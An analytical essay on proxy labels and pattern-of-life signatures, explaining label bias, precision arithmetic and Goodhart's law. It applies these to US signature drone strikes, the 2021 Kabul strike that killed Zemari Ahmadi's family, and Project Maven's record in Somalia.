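# Proxy labels and pattern-of-life signatures: classifying people by what can be observed instead of the property that matters

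## What a proxy label is and how it differs from the property that matters

A proxy label is a recorded outcome or category that people use to train or evaluate a classifier because they cannot observe the property that matters. The *property that matters* is the fact about a person that would justify killing, detaining, investigating or treating them. Armies, police forces, hospitals and welfare offices all sort people by proxy, sometimes with a statistical model and sometimes with only a written rule.

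Taking part in hostilities is one such property. Under the laws of war, a civilian can become a lawful target by doing so, but not by being an adult man. A drone camera can show roughly whether someone is an adult man but not whether he is fighting, so people may use a phrase like "military-age male" as if it meant "combatant". Having large medical bills similarly differs from being very ill. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use the term *signature* for a set of observable traits or behaviours that they treat as enough to act against someone whose identity they do not know. Their term *pattern of life* means the record of a person's movements, contacts and routines built up through surveillance over time.

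Using a proxy is not in itself a mistake. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that predicting medical costs follows naturally from the way institutions produce data, though a machine-learning researcher might attribute it to naivety. Hospitals keep billing records because insurers require them. Most institutional data exists for administration, and anyone who later builds a classifier has to start with that data.

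### Labels and features

A proxy can be either an input to a classifier or the label it predicts. Suppose a tax office wants to find people who hide income. It has files on past audits, some of which ended in a penalty, and it trains a model to predict penalties from occupation, cash deposits and late filing. These three observable inputs are *proxy features*, and the penalty is the *proxy label*. The data doesn't record whether each person hid income, which is the property that matters.

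A bad label is much harder to detect than weak features. If occupation and deposits have little to do with penalties, the model predicts penalties badly, and the office sees this when it compares the predictions with old cases it held back for testing. But suppose inspectors seldom audit landlords and, when they do, seldom open the right accounts. Landlords who cheat are then recorded as honest taxpayers. The model reproduces this error, and because the test cases contain it too, the model appears highly accurate. Passi and Barocas (2019) write in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when the same process has mislabelled the training data and the test data, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes.

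Computer science researchers often call whatever labels they have "ground truth", which makes it easier to mistake a proxy for the property that matters. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, object to this usage and distinguish the inputs X, the observed proxy Y, and the unobserved target Y\* that the human decision maker has in mind. In a stricter sense, ground truth is a determination of the property that matters, based on evidence independent of the classifier's inputs. For the tax office, that might mean selecting taxpayers at random and going through all their accounts. Asking experts to label cases by hand does not necessarily solve the problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human label as a measurement that reflects both the property and the annotator's habits of thought and working conditions.

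The label may also depend on what the institution did. The tax office sees penalties only among people it chose to audit. In medicine, Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the cost of care while improving the patient's health, so the recorded outcome and the property move in opposite directions. A decision maker often needs the *counterfactual target*, the outcome a person would have had without the intervention, but no file contains it for anyone who received the intervention.

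A signature may involve no trained model. An analyst writes down some traits and treats a match as sufficient. The distinction between label and feature still applies, because any measure of the rule's performance depends on which recorded category is counted as a success.

### How error in a label reaches the score

Write S for having the property that matters, L for carrying the label, and X for a person's features. A model that has learned its task perfectly gives each person the probability of L, and that probability breaks down as follows:

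P(L | X) = P(L | S, X) · P(S | X) + P(L | not S, X) · P(not S | X)

The expression means that some people have the label because they have the property and it was recorded, while others have the label without having the property. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derive the same expression in terms of the chance that a true label gets flipped. Most of what one can say about proxy labels follows from it.

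Take the benign case. Suppose the record catches a fixed share *a* of people with the property, whatever their features, and wrongly marks a fixed share *b* of those without it. The formula then collapses to

P(L | X) = b + (a − b) · P(S | X)

which is a straight line. As long as *a* exceeds *b*, meaning that the label is likelier with the property than without it, the line slopes upwards, and ranking people by L puts them in exactly the order that ranking by S would. A very poor record can pass this test. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 1%, the files miss seven true cases in ten, and the hundred highest scores still belong to the hundred people likeliest to have the property. The scores themselves no longer mean what they seem to mean, though. Nobody's probability of carrying the label can exceed 30%, so an office that acts only on scores above 50% would never act.

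Problems arise when *a* and *b* vary with the features. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people. In group A, 20% have the property, and the record correctly marks 30% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. In group B, only 10% have the property, but the record correctly marks 80% of them and wrongly marks 3% of the rest.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
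| Have the property | 200 | 100 |
| Have it and carry the label | 60 | 80 |
| Lack it and carry the label | 8 | 27 |
| Carry the label in total | 68 (6.8%) | 107 (10.7%) |

A member of group A is twice as likely as a member of group B to have the property, but a model that predicts the label will rank group B higher, by a ratio of more than three to two. An engineer would find no defect in the model to fix. More data would only bring its estimates closer to 6.8% for group A and 10.7% for group B, and a test on fresh records would confirm the ranking because members of group B carry the label more often there too. Standard fairness audits may not catch this problem either. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity.

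*Label bias* is error in a proxy label that varies with group or features, so that a model trained on the label also learns the error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. When people's height is measured with a ruler, the errors are small and even out over repeated measurements. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging these reported heights doesn't remove the error, because it varies with sex.

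*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes errors that depend on the input as frequent in practice. But Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct when mistakes are concentrated among inherently ambiguous cases, given a further condition on how the two error rates differ. In one experiment, they used two methods to train models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, after flipping about 30% of the training labels, mostly for digits that were hard to tell apart. Both methods still classified about 95% of clean test digits correctly. They also show that a cut-off at 50% remains correct if the chance of a wrong label varies with the features but is the same for people with and without the property, and stays below one half. Using any other cut-off correctly requires knowing the error rates.

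These reassurances hold for digits and for tired annotators, but less well for records about people, where errors tend to depend on who gets audited or who can afford a doctor rather than on how ambiguous the case is.

### What share of the flagged people have the property

Even with a faultless label, a classifier that is right about most people can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Three quantities decide the matter. The *base rate* is the share of the screened population that has the property. The *miss rate* is the share of people with the property whom the classifier does not flag, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of people without it whom the classifier does flag. *Precision*, the share of flagged people who have the property, follows from Bayes' rule:

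precision = base rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 have the property, with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 people, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the property, is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. When the property is this rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Eliminating the misses would raise it only to 9%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 15%.

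The same arithmetic applies to published figures. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in American hospitals. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, so it flagged 33% of them, and it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Dividing 33% by 18% shows that a patient with an alert was about 1.8 times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. An alert therefore gave some information, but not much for a system that flagged nearly one patient in five.

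All three rates have to refer to the property. If an agency computes them against its proxy label, its precision figure measures how well it predicts the label, and that figure is usually higher than its precision for the property. In group B above, 27 of the 107 people who carry the label lack the property, so even a model that predicted the label perfectly would be wrong about roughly a quarter of the people it flagged there.

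### Goodhart's law and the highest scores

An agency troubled by false alarms can raise its *threshold*, the score above which it flags a person, and act on the extreme cases only. This helps less than one would expect. The reason belongs to a family of effects that go by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

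- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for whatever error pushed the score up.
- Extremal: very high scores arise in conditions where the usual relation between score and property no longer holds, as with a wind gauge in a storm beyond its design limit.
- Causal: whoever relies on the measure acts in a way that breaks its link with the property, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades and leaves their learning where it was.
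- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, act on the measure. The stock example is a perhaps legendary bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur even if nobody acts in bad faith and nothing in the world changes, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Suppose the property is a matter of degree, such as how much income a person hides, and the score equals the property plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with the same variance, and we measure everything from the average. If someone scores 4, the best estimate is that the property and the error contributed 2 each, because their distributions are identical. If someone scores 8, the best estimate of the property is 4. The expected property is always half the score, so the expected gap between them grows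 in proportion to the score.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that the share of a high score that reflects the property equals the squared correlation between score and property, however many candidates one selects from. If the property and the error have equal variances, the correlation is about 0.71 and the share is one half. The same rule gives a different share when the variances are unequal. At a correlation of 0.9, about a fifth of any high score is still error.

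In this model a higher score is still better evidence than a lower one, but that depends on the errors being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely. The tax office can easily meet such errors, since a person who has just sold a house may show a larger deposit than almost any tax evader. A search for the very largest deposits will therefore turn up house sellers.

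*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which restates these mechanisms, says explicitly that they do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful. It advises validating a proxy under the selection it will guide. A correlation across the whole population is weak evidence about the few hundred people at the top of the list, whom the agency will act on.

### How a policy aim becomes a target variable

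People choose a label when they turn a broad aim into a variable that a model can predict, a process known as *problem formulation*. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. The employer may want people who are personable, but that quality is hard to define and harder to record, while sales figures are easy to monitor. So the employer judges who would be good at the job by who has the highest predicted sales.

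One of the two researchers also followed such a translation from the inside, working for six months with the data science team of a large American internet company. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads. After some argument, the business side defined a good lead as someone a dealer could finance. Because dealers differ, this came to mean someone a particular dealer would approve. But few dealers shared their approval decisions. Market research suggested that approval was much more likely for people with credit scores above 500, and the company had rough scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

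Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each link was reasonable given the one before it, but the last was some distance from where the managers had begun. The project then failed even at predicting the last proxy. Many scores were given as a range from 476 to 525, which straddles the cut-off, and the models separated the people in that range hardly better than a coin toss. A business analyst explained the failure by describing why people with bad credit are difficult to tell apart. The analyst no longer mentioned the quality of leads and treated the proxy as the goal.

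Practitioners have an incentive to let this happen. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents fifteen data scientists' accounts of how they picked their target variables in education and healthcare. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One would drop a project if the model scored below 0.7 on a common scale of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing. They were more flexible about whether the variable captured the intended concept. One participant, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, started with a heart condition but found it hard to predict. The participant switched to a measure of kidney function closely related to biomarkers already among the inputs, and that overlap may explain the new model's success. The participant accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for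 the clinic.

Another participant did give up a project. The model predicted coeliac disease test results well, but only patients who already looked ill to their doctors had been tested, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. No accuracy figure would have revealed this flaw. A team can measure performance against a label with a single number but can't do the same for doubts about the label, so under pressure it will tend to drift towards labels that are easy to predict.

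Social scientists have worried about this problem for longer, and Jacobs and Wallach apply their vocabulary to classifiers. A *construct* is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the risk that someone will commit a crime. Researchers *operationalise* a construct by making assumptions, which form a *measurement model*, about how it relates to things they can observe. The simplest example is using income to measure socioeconomic status, which assumes that the two are the same. That assumption is wrong for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

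*Construct validity* is the degree to which measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological testing. It differs from reliability, which means getting the same answer twice. Jacobs and Wallach mention a failure of reliability in which a statistical model of teaching effectiveness gave a New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. If a method classified every figure on a road by age and sex and gave the same results every time, it would be reliable, but it would not establish who was fighting.

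Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for it into seven parts. The measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else (content validity). They should agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not correlate with something different, such as race or wealth, more strongly than the construct itself does (discriminant validity). They should help predict related facts that were not used to build the measure (predictive validity) and support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens to people once an institution uses the measurements.

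Agreement with other measures is perhaps the easiest of these to misread. If two tax offices each train a model on past penalties, the models will probably pick out similar people, and each office may take the match as confirmation. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with a poorly validated one gives a false sense of security. Both models learn the errors in the penalty label, so they will agree even where the label is wrong, as it may be for landlords whom nobody audited.

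## Signature strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Kabul

American officials sort drone strikes by what they know about the target. In a *personality strike*, they aim at a person they have identified. One such strike killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda preacher, in Yemen in 2011. In a *signature strike*, they do not know who the target is, but fire because the person's behaviour or appearance matches traits they associate with terrorism. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller said in a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013) that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of American drone attacks.

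Heller gives two supporting figures in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Reuters reported in 2010 that only about 40 (8%) of the 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008 were leaders or organisers whose identities the CIA could have known in advance. In 2011, an American official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. This doesn't show that signatures work, because the official counted only successes. If there were ten signature strikes for every personality strike, the average signature strike killed only a fifth as many wanted terrorists as the average personality strike. Precision also depends on who else died, which the official did not mention.

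Signatures often come from long surveillance, though a drone operator can notice some in a moment. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) describes strikes based on a sustained pattern of life. Drones film a place continuously, and software separates the recordings into individual movements and the networks that connect them. The National Security Agency's SKYNET programme searched phone records for similar patterns. Officials told reporters that they relied on "days" of drone footage along with other sources, according to ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*.

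Longer surveillance gives analysts more information about a man's routine, but not about how unusual that routine is. Visiting the same house every evening is evidence against him only if fighters do this more often than other men. To find out, analysts would have to watch a sample of ordinary households just as closely. Without that comparison, they can't estimate the false alarm rate.

### How "military-age male" became a signature

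Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* traces the practice to the first American targeted killing outside a battlefield. In November 2002, American and Yemeni forces were watching Abu Ali al-Harithi, whom they suspected of helping to plan the bombing of the warship USS Cole. His group left a compound in two cars, with the men in one and the women in the other. An analyst recognised al-Harithi's voice on a satellite phone in the men's car, and a CIA drone destroyed the car, killing al-Harithi and five other men, including an American citizen the CIA had not known was there. An official later said the CIA would not have fired if the women had been in the same car. This was a personality strike against al-Harithi, but what mattered about the other passengers was that they were men sitting near him.

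The CIA adopted signature strikes as a regular method in Pakistan in early 2008, under President George W. Bush. Operators could now hit a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, without confirming that a particular leader was present, as long as they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Bush relaxed the standard again that summer, and an official later said of the new one, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

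President Barack Obama inherited the programme. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whom Zenko cites, Obama did not realise at first that he was authorising strikes on unidentified people. The CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there", men it associated with terrorist activity, without necessarily knowing who they were. Obama replied that this was not good enough for him. But he let the strikes in Pakistan continue, and in April 2012 he allowed the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to carry them out in Yemen too.

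The US government has never published its list of signatures. ProPublica collected examples that officials, mostly anonymous, had given to reporters, and some are much more closely related to taking part in hostilities than others. In one case, drone operators had watched people assembling a car bomb, which is close to observing participation directly. Other signatures included travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, being in a large group of armed men, and associating with known militants. Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, said that the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials described the rules for Yemen as stricter, usually requiring signs of a plot against Americans, but some experts thought that strikes there had also hit militants who were fighting only the Yemeni government.

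Zenko notes that American military doctrine doesn't define "military-age male", and that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan soldiers could require a biometric scan of any male from fifteen to seventy. The term was already in use in Vietnam. Colin Powell, who served there as an army officer, recalled in his memoirs that a helicopter pilot who saw a suspicious-looking man of military age would fire in front of him, and would aim at him if he moved. Anyone might run from gunfire, so the pilot helped cause the behaviour he took as proof of hostile intent.

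### The counting rule

*Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) quotes a May 2012 New York Times report on how the Obama administration counted people killed in strikes. Several officials said the method amounted to treating all military-age men in the target area as combatants, unless the government later obtained "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". Counterterrorism officials defended it as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good.

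This is a claim about the base rate. A man standing near an al-Qaeda commander may be much more likely to be a fighter than a man chosen at random. But officials who apply the rule treat every such man as certain to be a fighter, instead of estimating the probability and counting a corresponding share of the dead as civilians.

When officials use "military-age male" both to choose targets and to count results, age and sex are proxy features in the decision to fire and then supply the proxy label for judging whether the strike succeeded. Suppose a series of strikes kills 100 men of military age, of whom 60 were fighters and 40 were civilians. Officials later use new intelligence to clear one in twenty of the civilians. The official record then shows 98 combatants and 2 civilians, although the true precision was 60%. If the agency adopts a much worse signature and only 20 of the next 100 men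 killed are fighters, the same rate of clearance produces a record of 96 combatants and 4 civilians. Recorded precision has fallen by only two percentage points while true precision has fallen by two-thirds, so nobody could use the record to tell whether a signature was any good.

Few of the dead are likely to be found to have been civilians. Someone would have to find out who they were, and in a signature strike the agency didn't know this when it fired. It has little reason to send investigators into a remote district to identify a man it has already counted as a dead combatant.

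A rule based on age and sex would leave adult men out of the civilian count but not women and children, and the American record in Somalia fits that. US Africa Command announced that a strike near the town of El Buur in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). When The Intercept (2020) compared the command's position with independent records, these two were still the only civilian casualties the command had acknowledged from more than a decade of operations in the country. Chance could explain why neither was an adult man, and the first announcement had wrongly counted even these two as terrorists.

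The worldwide figures are just as hard to check. In 2016 the government said that counterterrorism strikes in Libya, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen had killed 64 to 116 civilians and 2,372 to 2,581 combatants from 2009 to 2015, which would make civilians about 2% to 5% of the dead. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, points out that the government gave no dates or details. It also cites a count by the research organisation New America of 394 to 570 civilians killed in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The two totals cover different countries and periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many deaths the government missed.

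The rule may have been less crude than the Times made it sound. A commenter on the Opinio Juris post noted that readers had only a reporter's version of what unnamed people understood a document to mean. Another pointed out that military lawyers assess a target before an attack, which is a separate task from counting the dead afterwards. The Times described a counting method, so the claim that officials also selected targets by age and sex depends on other evidence, such as Munter's definition and the deputy director's remark to Obama.

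The administration eventually denied it as well. In a May 2013 fact sheet, the White House said that men of military age could be non-combatants and that the government did not treat all of them near a target as combatants. Until then, officials had mostly avoided the subject. Zenko lists speeches in which four senior members of the administration defended strikes on terrorist leaders or specific individuals but didn't mention signature strikes. When asked about signature strikes in April 2012, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, answered that he had been talking about strikes on individuals. Anonymous officials said that the criteria had become tighter, but Zenko could confirm only a new name, "terrorist attack disruption strike". Heller had argued that critics could take anonymous officials at their word until the government disowned their statements and explained its position.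 The fact sheet disowned the rule but didn't explain how the government decided which men to count as civilians.

### Heller's two questions

Much of the debate about drones concerned whether the United States could use force in Pakistan or Yemen at all. Heller argues that even if self-defence justifies crossing a border, the attacker still needs a separate legal justification for killing the particular person. Michael Schmitt makes the same distinction in *Drone Law* (2014), although he takes a much more favourable view of American drone policy. In his view, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, determines who is a lawful target.

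For any signature strike, Heller asks whether the signature was legally sufficient to make the person targetable, and whether there was enough evidence that the person was doing what the signature describes. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes. A better camera can help only with the second question, by showing more clearly whether the person's behavior fits the signature. It can't narrow the gap between the signature and the property that matters, which is the subject of the first question.

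He applied these tests to several of the fourteen or so signatures known from press reports and judged two adequate. Forces may attack unidentified people who are transporting weapons, but not people who are merely armed, since nearly all men in Yemen carry guns. They may also attack a known al-Qaeda compound, but one used mainly for civilian purposes is a lawful target only while it is in military use.

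Heller found that three signatures could never justify a strike: being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling as a group of armed men in trucks through territory that al-Qaeda controls. The UCLA summary attributes this to a lack of evidence, but Heller's published reasoning, at least on the first two, is mainly legal. *Drones, My Lai, and Prosecuting the Powerful* (2012), an article on an anti-war site, quotes his draft, in which he argues that nobody can infer membership of an armed group from a man's age and location, because membership requires actual and continuous participation in hostilities. Even certainty about his age and location would not make him a lawful target.

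He argues similarly that consorting with militants shows at most that someone sympathises or collaborates with them. In 1985 a United Nations human rights body condemned the killing of Salvadoran peasants whom the army believed sided with the rebels. It said that people who sympathise with insurgents, accompany them or supply them with food remain civilians. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later held that collaborators become military targets only if they take a direct part in hostilities.

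The signature "facilitating terrorist activity" could be lawful or unlawful depending on what the United States meant by it. Heller would allow strikes on people who guide an armed group, gather military intelligence in enemy territory or supply ammunition during fighting, but not on people who only recruit, spread propaganda, provide financing, or give fighters food or lodging. "Facilitating" covers all of these activities, so people within the same agency could approve very different strikes under the same signature.

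The evidence question is harder to settle because international law has no agreed standard for how certain an attacker must be. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to presume that a person is a civilian if doubt remains. The United States never ratified that treaty, and the Pentagon's manual on the law of war rejected that presumption until a revision in 2023. The government also classified its signatures and evidence, so outsiders had to infer them from cases in which it had clearly killed the wrong people.

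### The case for signature strikes

The best defence of signature strikes starts from the law of war, which has never required soldiers to know the names of the people they shoot. *Targeted Warfare* (Pildes, 2013) explains that someone was traditionally an enemy because he belonged to the opposing force, whatever he had personally done. A uniform is a good signature of membership because armies issue uniforms to their own members and civilians rarely wear them.

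Many lawyers extend this reasoning to insurgents. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, writes that members of an organised armed group are generally considered targetable because of their membership, without proof that they are directly taking part in hostilities. Critics who want evidence that each person committed a hostile act would then be demanding more than the law requires. Defenders can add that a drone crew may watch someone for days, while an infantryman often has seconds, and that the alternatives might kill more people. Henry Crumpton, a former CIA official, invited critics to compare drone strikes with the firebombing of Dresden.

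This defence answers the claim that signature strikes are unlawful as such, which Heller doesn't make. It also changes the property that matters from fighting to belonging to an armed group. Attackers still have to establish that someone belongs, and Gaggioli calls how to do so one of two crucial questions that raise legal and practical difficulties. Insurgents have no uniform, so attackers have to rely on age, sex, weapons and company instead, and many civilians in the same districts share these traits.

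Analysts could make up for weak features with better intelligence. CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank, warns that it is difficult to determine whether people are directly involved even in a hostile group's supporting infrastructure without several types of intelligence collected over a long period. Heller doubts that the CIA usually had such intelligence. Signature strikes mostly killed low-level and mid-level militants, who are unlikely to justify an expensive investigation. The most controversial strikes were in the tribal areas of Pakistan and parts of Yemen, where the United States probably had few informants and intercepted few communications. The legal defence is therefore strongest for well-documented targets, which signature strikes were least likely to involve.

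In the abstract of *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, Heller (2013) writes that some signature strikes clearly comply with the rule that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. Others break it as a matter of law, or could comply only with evidence that the United States was unlikely to have. He thinks most, but not all, of the strikes that the law of war allows would violate human rights law where it applies. He also thinks the unlawful strikes would be difficult to prosecute as war crimes, because a prosecutor would have to prove an intention to kill civilians. He expects both progressives and conservatives to dislike these conclusions.

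### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The last American drone strike before the withdrawal from Afghanistan hit Kabul, where reporters could check who had died. They could seldom do this in the tribal areas of Pakistan, so the Kabul strike shows in unusual detail how observers build a signature out of ordinary behaviour.

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. Commanders expected another attack within days. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, later said that a white Toyota Corolla had come up repeatedly in intelligence, which also linked a compound in the city to the group's planners. On the morning of 29 August, drone crews saw a white Corolla at that compound and followed it for about eight hours.

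The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of Nutrition and Education International, an American charity that fed malnourished Afghans. The charity owned the car. Military officials told the New York Times that they didn't know who he was when they fired and had judged him by what he did that day. That makes this a signature strike in substance, although the military described it as a defence against an imminent threat. The Times reconstructed his movements from security-camera footage and interviews with colleagues and relatives, and published the result on 10 September.

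| What the military observed | How it interpreted this | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla near a suspected safe house in the morning | The car from the intelligence reports | Driving to work, and picking up colleagues and a laptop on the way |
| Several stops around the city with other men | A route set by Islamic State, which officials believed they had overheard giving the driver instructions | Taking colleagues to the office, and to a police station to ask the Taliban for permission to distribute food |
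| Men loading heavy containers into the car in the afternoon | Explosives | Taking home water from a hose at the office, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped |
| The car pulling into a courtyard a few kilometres from the airport | A last chance to stop an attack | Arriving home, where children came out to meet him |

Shortly before five o'clock, a drone fired one Hellfire missile into the courtyard. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The youngest was two years old.

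The four observations could have left a low probability that this car carried a bomb, even though each was compatible with an attack and together they may have seemed convincing. Suppose that Kabul had 10,000 white Corollas, one of which carried a bomb, and that each observation was four times as likely for the bomber's car as for any other. If the observations were independent, they would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, and the chance that this was the right car would be about 2.5%. If each was ten times as likely for the bomber's car, the chance would be about one half.

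The observations weren't independent. Once a crew believes that a driver is a bomber, it tends to see explosives in whatever he loads into the boot. A container of water then adds to the crew's confidence, even though carrying water is no evidence that he is dangerous.

Officials also took the aftermath as evidence that the car had contained explosives, saying that a large secondary explosion had followed the missile. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Weapons experts who examined the scene for the Times found no sign of a second major blast. On 17 September McKenzie acknowledged that the strike was a mistake, that Ahmadi and his family were unlikely to have had any connection with Islamic State, and that a gas tank had probably caused the flare seen after the missile hit. The warning about a Corolla had some basis, however, as Islamic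 State fired rockets at the airport from a similar car the morning after the strike, near one of the places where Ahmadi had stopped.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, presented the results of an official review on 3 November. He found that errors in carrying out the strike had combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch, though Said noted that someone would have had to be looking for the child to notice. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law, including the law of war, and no criminal negligence. He left any discipline to commanders, and in December the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished.

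Said recommended measures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. Someone assigned to argue against the crew's interpretation might well have asked whether the containers held water. But that person would still need to know how many innocent drivers in Kabul would look as suspicious after eight hours of surveillance, and none of the recommendations would provide that number.

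### Project Maven and the Airwars study

The Pentagon had already begun to automate part of this surveillance. It launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to military targeting and logistics, and its main platform is now used in every American combatant command, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Maven's developers trained computer-vision models to find objects in drone footage and built tools that combine this with radar, satellite and other data to track targets and analyse patterns of life. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took over.

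The first Project Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's news summary *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives a more recent figure of roughly 60%, which it attributes to the Defense Department. These percentages measure how well the software recognises things such as vehicles, which is a much narrower question than whether strikes kill the right people, because even a model that scored 100% could not show whether a driver was a fighter.

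In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the raid Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat because it was close to a raid.

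Shabibi's study also examines whether Maven affected civilian deaths. Airwars collaborated on the study and published it as *Maven's dawn* (2026). According to Manson, Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Its models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny reports the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

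| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. If the later strikes had killed civilians at the earlier average rate, they would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from around 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153. With numbers this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in four even if the underlying share had not changed.

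Shabibi acknowledges that other things changed too. In 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Forces there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

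The comparison is also difficult because the looser rules took effect in the spring of 2017, months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes part of the escalation. The Mail & Guardian, citing Amnesty International, reports at least 35 air strikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. If Amnesty and Airwars counted in similar ways, more than half of the 64 strikes in the two years before Maven were in 2017. The part of the rise that came before Maven cannot be attributed to it. The newspaper also reported that the new rules were loose enough to make all military-aged males in Somalia military targets. Africa Command told Amnesty that Amnesty's findings did not appear likely, citing intelligence it could not disclose.

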